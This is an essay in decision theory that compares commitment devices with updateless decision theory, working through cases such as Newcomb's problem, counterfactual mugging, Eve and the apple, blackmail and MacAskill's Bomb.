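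The common view that an agent should never expect free information to leave it worse off holds only under the conditions of Good's theorem, which Osborne's game doesn't meet. The argument also doesn't apply to the causal agent, who would take both boxes with or without the blindfold and so wouldn't pay for it. To criticise her, Yudkowsky and Soares need a different argument, that people who follow their theory end up richer. They concede this, writing that this argument gives force to the others, and that they would plausibly endorse blinding or binding oneself if it were important for getting better results.

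A causal theorist would say that the agent gains nothing by paying for the blindfold, because the box was already full or empty when she put the blindfold on. An evidential theorist would reply that people who pay for the blindfold nearly always find a million dollars. Both are right about the facts, but they disagree about whether a reason to act must be something the act would cause.

### When the causal agent refuses to look

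Causal agents have their own reasons to avoid information, as two of Schwarz's examples show. In one, "Rain", you must take either a black box or a white box, and you can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor put $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one if she predicted that you would look. If she predicted that you would not look, she put $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. You initially think the two predictions are equally likely.

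A causal agent reasons that looking can't change what is in the boxes, so the white box is worth an average of $1 and the black box 50 cents. If she doesn't look, she will take the white box. If she looks, she will become confident that the predictor foresaw this, and she will take the black box. By her present probabilities, looking will therefore cost her 50 cents, so she refuses to look.

The weather has nothing to do with the boxes, but when she looks out of the window she also learns that she has looked, and this changes her mind about where the money is. Schwarz says the example violates the condition that the probability of each finding must not depend causally on what one chooses. That is correct if we count having looked as part of the finding.

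She could prevent the loss, as she calculates it, by binding herself to take the white box whatever she sees. But this would be an odd remedy, because if she looked, she would usually leave with nothing. The predictor is reliable, so people who look usually find the money in the black box. She would usually get $1 if she looked without the commitment, and $2 if she didn't look.

An evidential agent would refuse to look from the start, because looking is evidence that she can get at most $1. No commitment about the boxes could make up for that, because the predictor, like the bookmaker with the strict employer, ignores what she does afterwards.

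In Schwarz's other example, "Middle Knowledge", you again choose between a black and a white box. A psychologist has worked out which one you would take if you had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that box and nothing in the other. Somebody who saw her do this slips you a note that says which box has the dollar, and you think the note has a 90% chance of being right. If you don't read it, you can expect to get the dollar, because the psychologist has put it in the box you will choose. If you read it, you will take the box it names and expect only 90 cents.

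Here Good's proof fails because it assumes that an uninformed choice is worth only as much as the best act looks now. Suppose the causal agent doesn't yet know which box she would take. She gives each an even chance of containing the dollar, so the best act appears to be worth 50 cents, and 90 cents with the note looks like an improvement. But choosing without the note is worth a full dollar to her, because whichever box she chooses will contain the dollar. The assumption is harmless in evidential theory, since taking the black box would itself be evidence that the dollar is there. An evidential agent therefore also values the uninformed choice at $1 and leaves the note unread.

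Commitment helps in this case only if she chooses the box as she would have without the note, and then sticks to that choice when she reads it. If she tosses a coin and binds herself to the result, she can expect 50 cents. If she makes up her mind before reading the note, she may not need to bind herself, because her own choice is a more reliable sign of where the dollar is than the note.

### Committing after the forecast

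A commitment made after the forecast can even hurt a causal agent, because she ignores what her choice reveals about the forecast. Schwarz's *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* discusses an example of Ahmed's in which she makes two choices and learns nothing relevant between them. First she faces a version of Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor forecast that she would take only one box. Then, before opening anything, she must bet on whether the forecast was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

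When the time comes to bet, she will be confident in the predictor and bet that the forecast was right, so she can take one box and expect $125. But if she could make both choices at once after the forecast, a causal agent couldn't choose that plan, because taking both boxes and betting that the forecast was wrong would pay $50 more than taking one box and betting that it was right, whatever the forecast was. She couldn't settle on taking both boxes either. If she planned to, she would expect the predictor to have foreseen it, and it would then seem better to take one box and bet that the forecast was wrong.

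Schwarz calculates that, if the predictor can't foresee how her indecision would end, she would have to remain undecided between these two plans and would expect only $75. The power to fix both choices would therefore cost her $50, at least on the version of causal theory he prefers, which picks the best option that she wouldn't want to abandon after choosing it. If she had this power before the forecast, she could commit to taking one box and betting that the forecast was right, and get $125.

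He concludes that even a rational agent whose preferences stay the same can act differently from how she planned, because she controls only her present choice. When she plans as if she also controlled her later choice, she misdescribes her situation.

### Is predictability a fault?

The evidential agent loses $979,000 by looking because the predictor can tell what she will do. We could therefore blame her predictability and leave commitment out of it. To test this, compare her with an evidential agent whom nobody can predict, so that the forecast is right only half the time:

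| | Doesn't look | Looks | Looks, and has bound herself to one box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast is right 99% of the time | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,000 |
| The forecast is right 50% of the time | $501,000 | $501,000 | $500,000 |

The unpredictable agent takes both boxes whether or not she looks, so looking never hurts her. But she has about half as much money as a predictable agent who stays ignorant or commits herself. An agent who was sure to see inside the box would prefer to be unpredictable if she couldn't commit, but predictable if she could, since a commitment to take one box is valuable only if the predictor can foresee that she will keep it. In Newcomb's problem, then, predictability harms her only if she is going to do the wrong thing, because it lets the predictor fill the box according to what she is going to do.

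With these prizes, an evidential agent loses by looking whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. At 60%, she would expect $600,000 without looking and $401,000 if she looked. She could make herself harder to predict by tossing a coin that the predictor can't foresee and taking one box on heads. Under the assumption used for the four policies, the box would then be full half the time, and she would expect $500,500. This is far more than $11,000, so the coin would be a sensible precaution for someone who had to look and whose only possible commitment was to follow the coin.

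"Middle Knowledge" gives an even clearer example of predictability helping an agent. An agent the psychologist couldn't predict would get 50 cents on average without the note and 90 cents with it, so she should read it. The predictable agent gets a dollar without the note. Reading it harms her because it leads her to make a choice the psychologist didn't forecast.

"Rain" is different, at least if we go by what people actually end up with. Someone who looks out of the window gets less because the predictor foresaw that she would look, and committing in advance to a box can't change that. If the predictor were only guessing, looking would make no difference to what she found in the boxes, so the harm comes from her being predictable. Learning about the weather plays no part in it, since someone who stood at the window with her eyes shut would also get less if the predictor counted that as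 looking.

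## Does updatelessness do the work of a commitment device?

An agent who is going to see inside the opaque box in Newcomb's problem can still expect $990,000 if a contract binds her to take only that box. An updateless agent can expect the same amount without a contract, because she takes only the opaque box whatever she sees. Several writers define updatelessness as doing what you would have bound yourself to do. If they are right, an updateless agent does not need a commitment device.

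### Eve and the apple

Satan cuts an apple in half, cuts the remaining half in half, and so on without end. He offers Eve the first piece after one minute, the second 30 seconds later, the third 15 seconds after that, and so on, so he has offered her every piece within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, so the first is worth 1/2, the second 1/4, and so on. If she accepts infinitely many pieces, God expels her from Eden, a loss of 10.

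Eve assumes that taking one piece doesn't affect whether she takes the others. Adding one piece can't turn a finite number of pieces into an infinite one, so taking it makes her better off whatever she does about the rest. She reasons this way about every piece, eats the whole apple, and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself to stop after 100 pieces, she would get almost the whole apple and stay in Eden.

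The puzzle comes from Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, which the journal *Mind* published in 2004. By binding they mean irrevocably committing oneself to a future course of action. On their view Eve makes no mistake, and some situations "exploit rational agents who are unable to self-bind". That diagnosis makes the puzzle relevant here, even though Eve's loss isn't an information loss, since she learns nothing she didn't expect and nobody predicts her.

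Arntzenius and colleagues reject the reply that Eve's choices are irrational as a series even if each is rational by itself. They argue that people face one decision at a time, so a norm that applied only to the whole series could not motivate anyone. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg*, a later paper on the puzzle, finds the result more troubling, because Eve resembles someone with intransitive preferences, who can be led through a cycle of choices and end up worse off, although nothing is obviously wrong with what she wants.

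### Doing what you would have bound yourself to do

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two meanings of "being able to bind oneself". An agent might have extra options, each of which leads directly to the outcome of some plan, or she might have the willpower to carry out whatever she plans. Willpower alone doesn't help an agent who follows standard decision theory, because if the theory forbids the next step of her plan when the time comes, she can't take that step and still follow the theory. So the defence of Eve must be about extra options.

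Meacham generalises that defence into the principle that a counterintuitive result doesn't count against a theory if it arises only for agents who can't bind themselves. He thinks the principle is wrong, because telling Eve that she would have been fine if she could bind herself is just telling her that she would have been fine in a different situation. He compares her to a man who must go to Aleppo or Damascus, while Death waits in whichever city Death has predicted he will choose. If the man had a coin whose fall Death couldn't predict, he would survive half the time. That gives him a good reason to want such a coin, but it doesn't excuse a theory that gives bad advice to a man without one.

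The excuse would be better if no rule could help Eve without giving her extra options. Meacham replies by constructing one that does, which he calls cohesive decision theory. A comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem the agent could face, where a decision problem consists of her probabilities, her utilities and the acts available to her at the time. The value of a strategy s is

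CoEU(s) = Σ c₀(w : s) · u₀(w),

the sum running over every way w the world could be. Here u₀ is her initial utility function, and c₀(w : s) is the initial probability of w on the supposition that she follows s. Causal and evidential theorists can each read that supposition in their own way. The rule tells her to find a strategy with the highest value and do what it prescribes for the problem in front of her. (In Eve's case no strategy is best, since 101 pieces are better than 100, so Meacham counts any that comes close enough.)

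Meacham's rule protects an evidential agent from losing money because of free information in a betting example he takes from Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1, so their expected values are 70 cents and −70 cents. Before each game, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win her bet. If she hears that she will win, a Red Sox bet pays $2 instead of $1. If she hears that she will lose, it costs her $1 instead of $2. An evidential agent therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and expects to lose $7 over ten games, whereas without the predictions she would expect to win $7. A causal agent keeps betting on the Yankees because the predictions don't affect who wins. Under the evidential version of Meacham's rule, the agent also bets on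 the Yankees, because she would have bound herself to that strategy before hearing any predictions.

This agent needs no contract or prior plan. Meacham stresses that his rule requires no willpower, foresight or earlier commitment, which separates it from McClennen's resolute choice. She can still act on what she learns, since a strategy can prescribe different acts for different beliefs, but she ignores it when deciding which strategy is best.

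Several people asked Meacham why anyone should do what seems reasonable by her initial probabilities instead of her present ones. He answers that if "reasonable" means maximising expected utility by her present probabilities, the question assumes that his rule is wrong. That is fair, but the case for the rule must then rest on its verdicts, and he concedes that some of those are strange too.

### Updateless decision theory

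Wei Dai had arrived at a similar rule from another direction. His post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) asks how an artificial agent's program should choose. The program receives an input X, made up of all its memories and sensory data, and must return an output Y. It has preferences about how various other programs will run, and one of those could be the universe it lives in. For each possible Y it forms a probability distribution P_Y over the ways E₁, E₂, … in which those programs could run, and it returns the Y that maximises

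Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) · U(E₁, E₂, …).

The input never removes a possibility from this sum. Suppose an agent starts with $100, as in Dai's example, and someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, he pays the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid on heads. If the prediction is certain to be right, paying on heads leaves the agent with nothing or with $10,100, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way. When the coin lands heads, Dai's agent pays because it still gives tails a probability of one half, whereas an agent that conditionalises on heads gives tails a probability of zero and refuses.

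An updateless agent can still learn in the ordinary way when learning is useful. Dai also has it predict the colours of balls drawn from an urn of five red and five white. Its best output after each draw is the proportion of red balls left, so after one red ball is drawn it outputs 4/9, as a Bayesian would.

According to *Timeline of decision theory*, the post appeared on 13 August 2009 and didn't yet use the name "updateless decision theory". Dai revised the rule the following February. *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (McAllister, 2011) describes the revised version. Before receiving any input, the program calculates the expected utility EU(f) of every mapping f from inputs to outputs and picks the best one, f*. When it receives the input X, it returns f*(X). Apart from being stated in terms of programs, this rule has the same form as Meacham's formula.

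In Osborne's game, it can matter whether an agent evaluates whole mappings from states to actions or one action at a time. Suppose Player 1 can read Player 2's policy. Player 2 can then get the same 2.5 as with the coin toss, but without a coin, by playing L in ω1 and the winning gamble in ω2, or the other way around. But if she decides separately in each state, her best action depends on what she expects to do in the other. If she expects to play L there, she should gamble here. If she reasons that way in both states, she gambles in both and gets 0.3. An agent who chooses the whole mapping at once avoids this by picking one of the two that yield 2.5.

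A comment under Dai's post simplifies the idea to doing what the program's creator would want. The program should return the output its creator would have listed for the input it received, given time to write a table of the best output for every possible input. Such a table would literally be a commitment device, and the program behaves as if it had one. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant later defined updateless decision theory in the same way, as recommending "whatever your earlier self would have committed to do".

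### One commitment to cover everything

If that is the definition, perhaps the theory should be called a theory of commitment, as Elias Schmied proposes in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, a post that was online by July 2026. His leading example is blackmail. A near-perfect predictor knows something embarrassing about you and can threaten to publish it unless you pay $100. Making the threat costs him a little, so he makes it only if he predicts that you will pay.

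Suppose that publication would cost you $1,000 and that he predicts you correctly 99% of the time. If your policy is to pay, he nearly always threatens you, and you expect to lose $99. If your policy is to refuse, he threatens you by mistake one time in a hundred, and you expect to lose $10. Once you have heard the threat, however, paying saves you $900. (He would also leave you alone if he knew that no threat could reach you, so open ignorance is a protection here too.)

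Schmied writes that everyone agrees you should commit to refusing if you can do so beforehand. Since the same is true of many other situations, he recommends committing now, once and for all, to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He assigns the content of that commitment to commitment theory, which studies how we should make our future selves act irrationally, and leaves decision theory to study which choices are rational. A critic of updatelessness could accept this division. Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory* holds that taking both boxes is rational even when both are transparent, but grants that most people who irrationally take one leave with a million dollars.

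Schmied calls the general commitment tautologically good, but that is true only if we specify which time "would have been" refers to. A causal agent who makes the commitment today will refuse blackmailers who predict her from now on. But, as with the contract in Newcomb's problem, she sees no benefit in committing to refuse one who made his prediction last week. Functional decision theory tells her to refuse him as well. Schmied mentions this problem but thinks it makes no difference to people, because nobody has been predicting them accurately enough. In Meacham's purer example, a predictor fills the boxes before the agent is born, and a causal agent still takes both even if she has every power to bind herself. A contract can't take effect before she signs it, whereas an updateless agent can judge policies from as early a point of view as she likes.

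In a comment on the LessWrong copy of Schmied's post, a reader Schmied calls Wei, evidently Wei Dai, objected to giving up the word "rational". He argued that we shouldn't agree to make our future selves irrational before ruling out an account on which people do what is rational at all times. Schmied replied that he was offering a way to start conversations with sceptics, and that he doesn't think the separation works in the end. He suggested that rationality might have two sides, one for choices and one for commitments. They seem to disagree mostly about a word, since both would refuse the blackmailer.

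Other replies asked whether anyone would really keep such a commitment. Schmied tests his proposal on a variant of a case by the philosopher William MacAskill. You can see a bomb in the left box, while taking the right box would only cover your living room in glitter. A predictor who errs once in a trillion trillion cases put the bomb there because he predicted that you would see it and take the right box. If he had predicted left, the left box would be empty. A policy of taking the left box almost certainly spares you the cleaning, so a person who accepts tiny risks of death for small conveniences would commit to it, and would now have to take the left box and burn to death. One reader thought the obvious answer was not to take it. Schmied says that whether anyone could go through with it is an empirical question. He is right, but a machine that opens the left box for you would remove that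 question.

### Following through and being believed

A public contract makes the person who signs it follow through, and it gives other people a reason to believe that she will. Updatelessness only ensures the follow-through, as we can see by giving Player 2 an updateless mind and changing nothing else in Osborne's game.

Suppose Player 1 can't detect her policy. Then her policy doesn't affect what he plays, so her best policy ex ante is to gamble in both states, just as an updating player would. He expects this and plays T, so she gets 0.3 even though she would stick to any policy she chose.

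Now suppose that he can read her policy. As we saw, she then gets 2.5 without a commitment device. A causal player who updates would gamble in both states, since his move doesn't depend causally on hers, and he would see this in her policy and play T. An evidential player might get 2.5 without being updateless, because as long as she hasn't seen his move, playing L is evidence that he has played B. But if she sees him play B before she chooses, her choice gives her no further evidence about his move, so she gambles too, while the updateless player still keeps to her policy.

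A functional decision theorist could object that Player 1's expectations always depend on her policy. He forms them by thinking about how someone like her would reason, so if she reasons her way to L, he should expect L. That is correct if he can reproduce her reasoning, but then he can read her policy. If he thinks only about a typical player and would expect the same of anyone in her position, her decision won't affect his expectations.

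It also isn't enough for Player 1 to know that she is updateless. Suppose he hears that most people in her position are updateless, infers that they play L, and so plays B. His choice then depends on a statistic and not on her, so her best policy is to gamble, and she gets 3. Unlike someone who always keeps her promises, an updateless person keeps one only when keeping it was part of the best policy, which depends on whether anybody could tell that she would. A machine that plays L for her will do so whether or not Player 1 can see it.

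The bookmaker from the racing example has the same difficulty. An updateless gambler would bet whichever forecast she saw, if that persuaded him to take her bet. But an ordinary gambler would claim to be updateless too, since she could expect 32.5 cents if he believed her. He loses 30 cents on average to a pretender and breaks even with an updateless gambler, so he refuses if he has any doubt. The updateless gambler could offer him a fee out of the 5 cents' worth of fun she gets from betting. Even if she offered the full 5 cents, he would have to be at least five-sixths sure that she was updateless before he accepted. A deposit that she forfeits if she doesn't bet would solve the problem whether or not she is updateless.

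Some philosophers doubt that the two functions can be separated. David Velleman argues that you can't commit yourself unless you can make sense of yourself from the point of view of the person you are dealing with. *Conspiracy, Commitment, and the Self* (2010) rejects his argument but agrees that we can't separate the question of how to commit yourself from the question of how to present your commitments to others. This may be true of how people form commitments, but the payoffs are easy to separate. Player 2 gets 0.2 if she sticks to L and Player 1 doesn't believe that she will, and she gets 3 if he believes she will stick to L and she gambles.

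Newcomb's problem and the blackmail case both include a predictor who is nearly always right. He already knows what the agent will do, so she doesn't need to convince him and lacks only the ability to follow through. That explains why updatelessness looks like a complete substitute for a commitment device in the examples that decision theorists prefer. Game theorists mostly write about rivals who can't read each other's intentions. One reader of Schmied's post asked whether they had just committed to always saying $9 in a $10 ultimatum game, where one person proposes how to split the money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Suppose this means refusing less than $9. If the proposer can read that policy, he offers $9. If he can't, he will probably offer less, and a person whom a device binds to refuse will get nothing. An updateless person would take the offer, because refusing was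 never a good policy against someone who couldn't detect it.

### When nobody else has to know

Updatelessness and a commitment device can therefore help against another party only if that party responds to the agent's policy. Savage's shopper gains nothing from either. But in some of the earlier examples the problem was the agent's own later choices, and in those cases she can benefit even if nobody is watching. This is true of Eve and of someone with Allais's preferences, who can listen to the news about the lottery and still take the safe million.

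Whether updatelessness helps the smoker who expects to care less about her health at the party depends on which updateless rule she follows. If she follows the formula above, with today's concern for her health as her initial one, she smokes only if the harm is 3. Learning the harm then leaves her a third of a unit better off, as it would with a commitment device. Meacham also offers a version that uses initial probabilities but present utilities. Under that version, she judges policies at the party by what she cares about then, and the best policy is to smoke if the harm is 3 or 6. Learning the harm therefore still leaves her a third of a unit worse off by today's utilities.

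Even the first rule helps only someone who will follow it. Meacham describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of the local bar but believes that she will start drinking if she goes. The best strategy, judged by what would happen if she followed it, is to go and not drink. Under his rule, she should therefore go, even though she expects to give in, which he calls one of the rule's counterintuitive consequences. With a device that could stop her from drinking, she could go without having to trust herself.

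## Does updatelessness reach cases that no commitment device could?

The alcoholic can arrange a commitment device because she knows about the bar before she goes in. Anyone who uses a contract, a penalty or a machine must set it up beforehand, knowing roughly what it is for. That is impossible if it is already too late or if nobody has imagined the situation. An updateless agent needs no such preparation, so if updatelessness can do more than replace a device, it should do so in these cases.

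### When the coin has already landed

Dai's example with the fair coin is a version of the puzzle in Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). In Nesov's version, the coin lands tails and the predictor asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, the predictor would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. If you had known about the game in time, you could have signed a contract that fined you $1,000 for refusing. But you first hear of it after losing the toss, when paying gains you nothing. According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential agents both refuse.

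An evidential agent loses by hearing the result of the coin toss. If she had to decide whether to pay on tails without knowing how the coin had landed, her decision to pay would be good evidence that the predictor had foreseen it, so she would decide to pay and expect $4,950. If she will hear the result first, she will refuse to pay and can expect nothing.

On tails, people who pay end up $100 poorer than people who don't, so it is easy to sympathise with her refusal. But in a symmetric version, the predictor asks for $100 however the coin lands and gives you $10,000 if you would have paid on the other result. People who would pay on both results always gain $9,900, and people who would refuse on both gain nothing. An evidential agent would probably pay, because paying after heads is evidence that she would have paid after tails. A causal agent would still refuse, because her payment doesn't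 cause the reward.

A causal agent who expects to meet predictors has good reason to change how it makes decisions. Suppose it is a program that rewrites itself at noon on Monday. The new version will always act as the original would have bound it to act at noon on Monday. People who discuss these problems call the new version "Son of CDT" (CDT is short for causal decision theory).

Like any causal agent, the original sees no benefit in binding itself when a predictor has already made her forecast. In Newcomb's problem, the new version therefore takes one box if the predictor examined it on Tuesday, but both boxes if she examined the original on Sunday. Despite its perfect self-control, it does badly in the second case, only because she made her examination before the original changed itself into the new version.

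In counterfactual mugging, Son of CDT pays only if the predictor makes his forecast after the rewriting and the original agent did not know at noon that the coin had landed tails. An evidential agent that rewrote itself would need only the second condition, because its decision to become a payer would be evidence about the forecast even if the predictor had already made it.

An updateless agent has no such deadline, but an early point of view isn't enough by itself to favor taking one box. If a predictor bases the forecast on a scan of the agent's parents, the agent's policy doesn't cause the forecast, however early the agent imagines choosing it. The agent can see a benefit in taking one box only by taking into account some non-causal link between the policy and the forecast.

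Functional decision theorists hold that the agent's choice and the forecast in Newcomb's problem are linked because both depend on the agent's decision procedure. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) illustrates this link with a calculator. If you predict that it will show 76 for 34 + 42, your answer and the calculator's match because both depend on the addition function.

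*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (William MacAskill, 2019) objects that most predictors needn't work this way. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, a predictor can beat chance by learning where someone is from. Functional decision theorists would then have to take both boxes, although the appeal of taking one box doesn't seem to depend on the predictor's method.

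He also doubts that there is always a fact about whether two things run the same algorithm. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign wherever ours shows none, and none wherever ours shows one. It computes the negative of our answers if its minus sign means what ours does, but the same answers if the sign means the opposite.

An updateless agent could instead treat her policy as evidence, whatever the predictor's method. The pseudonymous blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, argues that this counts too many correlations. Suppose a gene makes people likely to take both boxes, and the predictor looks only at the gene. An updateless evidential agent would take one box, because that policy is evidence that she lacks the gene. She would do so even after a test showed that she has it, which is hard to defend. So updatelessness can cover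 cases settled before any contract could be made, but how many it covers depends on how one resolves the old dispute about which links between a choice and the world should count.

### When the coin is a digit of pi

In a postscript, Nesov makes the coin deterministic, so that it was practically certain to land tails all along. Someone who didn't know this could still give each side a probability of one half, and the coin could have landed heads if the world had started out differently.

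Suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. If the digit is odd, he asks you for $100. If it is even, he gives you $10,000, provided you would have paid had it been odd. The digit turns out to be odd, and it is odd in every possible world.

A commitment device still works if you hear about the game before anyone has calculated the digit. You think odd and even are equally likely, so a contract to pay is worth $4,950 to you. But if you already know the digit of pi, there may be no earlier time when it was unknown, whereas nobody knows the result of an ordinary coin toss beforehand. An artificial agent might have had the digit in memory from the first moment it ran, in which case no earlier version of the agent would have signed the contract.

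An updateless agent in this position needs a prior for judging policies, and its probabilities may not match any she ever held. If the prior gives an even digit probability q, a policy of paying has an expected value of $10,000q − $100(1 − q). This is positive whenever q is more than 1/101, so she should pay if the prior gives an even digit as little as a 1% chance. If q is zero, she should refuse.

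One candidate for her prior already includes all of mathematics. It gives probability one to the digit being odd, so she refuses to pay, like any agent who updates on her calculations. Another is the set of probabilities she would have after a small amount of calculation, too little to reach the digit. These give odd and even one half each, so she pays. But nothing in the problem determines how small that amount should be. The first decimal of pi is 1, and hardly anyone would think you should give $100 to a predictor who said he would have rewarded you had it been even. Yet a prior based on too little arithmetic would also give odd and even one half each for that digit.

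If the predictor picked the digit's position at random, she can treat his pick as the coin toss, since he might have landed on an even digit instead. This doesn't work if he was always going to use that position.

There is also a technical dispute about whether such a prior makes sense. Ordinary probability theory requires certainty about logical facts and everything that follows from them. Schwarz argues in *On Functional Decision Theory* that there are no good models for supposing something mathematically impossible. Mathematicians do this in proofs by contradiction, but they accept whatever follows from the supposition, and everything follows from a contradiction. Supposing that an odd digit is even would therefore imply both that the predictor pays you and that he refuses to.

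Schwarz objects to functional decision theory, which requires an agent to suppose that her decision procedure gives an answer it doesn't give. He suggests that she could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who chooses that way, which is at least possible. There is no similar substitute for supposing that the digit of pi is different from what it is.

An agent could avoid these difficulties by being updateless about what she observes but not about what she calculates. She would give up the gain from paying once she knows the digit, though she could still sign a contract before working it out. That seems a small loss if such games are rare, and she would not have to decide how much mathematics to ignore.

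### When nobody imagined the situation

Nesov's contract has to describe the predictor's request, and few people would think of writing such a contract before hearing of the game. A comment under his post points out that you needn't promise $100 to anyone who asks. You could promise to pay in exactly this situation or, more generally, "just compute your decisions on the spot". An updateless agent has an advantage over a commitment device because she can work out what she would have wanted to commit to after a case arises, without having listed it in a contract beforehand.

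A contract could also be general, like Schmied's commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone must then work out what the contract requires in each new case. If a judge does this and can punish the agent, the contract is still a commitment device, and it covers unforeseen cases only as well as the judge understands them. If the agent does it herself and nobody enforces the result, she is simply updateless. The only remaining limit on a general contract is the date it was made.

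Another comment gives a more everyday version of the puzzle. A company sells 100 lottery tickets at $100 each, and one wins $10,000. When the sellers reach your house, only two tickets are left, and one of them is the winner. You are out, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he asks you to repay the $100. You never agreed to this, but the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it.

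Some readers would pay Bob. Others noted that you have a relationship with him to maintain, and that you may want him to do the same again. It also isn't clear that he would have withheld the prize from someone who wouldn't have repaid him. If we remove the relationship and make the prize depend on your willingness to repay him, the case becomes counterfactual mugging, and it is much harder to hand over the $100.

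An updateless agent also needs probabilities for things she had never thought about in order to work out what she would have chosen. A reader of Nesov's post invented a second predictor, who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused to pay the first one. Suppose she will meet exactly one of them, and it will be the second with probability p. A policy of paying is worth $4,950(1 − p) and one of refusing is worth $10,000p, so paying is better only if p is below about one third.

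An updateless agent can't dismiss the second predictor on the grounds that she has now met the first and has no reason to believe in the second, because, as another reader objected, that reply relies on updating. If her prior makes the two equally likely, she refuses the first predictor even after meeting him. Defenders can say that a sensible prior gives the second predictor very little weight. That may be right, but with a contract she would at least have known what to do without having to settle that question or ask whether she may revise a policy as she becomes aware of new possibilities.

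### A bomb in plain sight

Schmied's glitter story is a variant of MacAskill's Bomb, the best-known objection to this way of choosing. In the original, taking the right box costs you $100 instead of covering your living room in glitter. The predictor, who again errs only once in a trillion trillion predictions, is long dead. She simulated you to make her prediction, and left a note saying that she predicted you would take the right box and therefore put the bomb in the left one. You are the last person in the universe, so nobody will respond to what you do.

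Suppose burning to death is as bad for you as losing a trillion dollars. A policy of taking the left box even if you see a bomb there has an expected cost of a trillionth of a dollar, because the predictor will almost certainly have left the box empty. A policy of paying when you see the bomb has an expected cost of almost exactly $100. An updateless agent therefore follows the first policy, so if it sees a bomb in the left box, it takes that box anyway and burns to death.

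Bomb is another case in which free information leaves an evidential agent worse off. With the boxes closed and no note, she would take the left box, regard this as near proof that it was empty, and pay nothing. If she can see inside, she can expect to pay $100. Being updateless would save her the $100, but she would have to accept a tiny chance of a horrible death.

MacAskill thinks any plausible decision theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you are certain what state the world is in and what each act will bring you, you should choose the act with the highest utility. Taking the left box violates this. He replies to the objection that nobody is ever completely certain of anything by saying that a similar principle for near certainty would do as well.

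The decision theorist Abram Demski gives the updateless reply in the comments. He judges a policy by its expected utility under the prior. MacAskill's description includes the predictor's error rate, which implies that other outcomes were possible, and Demski thinks we should count them. He adds that any decision problem should come with a well-specified way in which agents predictably get into it. Among the people such a predictor might test, those who would take the left box do best on average.

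MacAskill had already objected to judging choices by the prior. Suppose you once thought you preferred avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but then tasted both and preferred hummus. The prior seems to favour avocado, yet you should obviously choose hummus. Demski answers that the best policy by the old probabilities is to eat whichever you turn out to like. He is right about the sandwiches, because their contents don't depend on a prediction of your policy. In Bomb, following the best policy means not taking the best act, so his answer doesn't help there.

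Almost nobody who follows the policy in Bomb will ever burn, which helps the updateless side, but other examples lack this feature. In one from Bentham's Bulldog, everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep, and a predictor wakes you only if he predicts that you will painfully cut off your leg thirty years later. His predictions are 99.9% accurate, and being awake is worth far more to you than a leg. The best policy is to cut it off, and nearly everyone who follows that policy will have to do so. Parfit's traveller is in a similar position when she reaches the city, but her payment at least benefits the driver.

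In an example from Schwarz, the earlier event is a father's choice rather than a forecast. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he prefers a miserable life to none. He also has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If the theory recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. It therefore recommends having them, although he already exists and is certain to continue existing if he decides against it. Schwarz concludes that in this situation, followers of functional decision theory have much worse lives than followers of causal decision theory.

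Bomb is ambiguous because MacAskill doesn't say what the simulated person saw, as another comment under his post points out. If she saw an empty left box, she would have taken it, so the predictor should have left the real one empty too. In that version, if you see a bomb, you must have met the predictor's one mistake in a trillion trillion, and your best policy is to pay $100 for the other box. The updateless agent therefore survives, and burns only if the predictor showed the simulated person a bomb.

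In that version, some defenders say you can't tell whether you are the simulation. If you are, taking the left box ensures that the real person finds it empty. Bentham's Bulldog replies that we can stipulate that the simulation isn't conscious, so you know you aren't it. He adds that a selfish simulation wouldn't care what happened to the person outside.

The second reply is stronger. An accurate simulation would go through the same reasoning about consciousness and wrongly conclude that it was real, and the predictor would then place the bomb. Still, the defence has little to do with updatelessness. An agent who updates could also wonder whether she was a simulation, and neither agent could use the argument against a predictor who made predictions without running simulations.

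### Rational to be bound, irrational to act

MacAskill and Schwarz can agree that it would be good to be someone who takes the left box, but they deny that this makes taking it rational. Schwarz calls it standard lore that an agent would sometimes be better off being irrational. In his version of the blackmail case, the blackmailer demands only $1 to keep a secret that would ruin you. You would have been better off as someone who refuses, but Schwarz says you should pay, since "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table."

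On this view, it might have been rational to bind yourself beforehand, but if you didn't, it is irrational to refuse now. Schwarz admits that this isn't much of an objection, because neither side can prove its judgement from premises the other accepts.

MacAskill separates the standard for judging an act from the procedure for choosing one. In chess, for example, whoever gives checkmate wins, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will probably do worse than one who follows rules of thumb about openings. MacAskill proposes "Global CDT", which assesses acts, characters and rules by the expected utility of what they cause. It can then be right to become someone who refuses blackmailers, but wrong to refuse when blackmailed.

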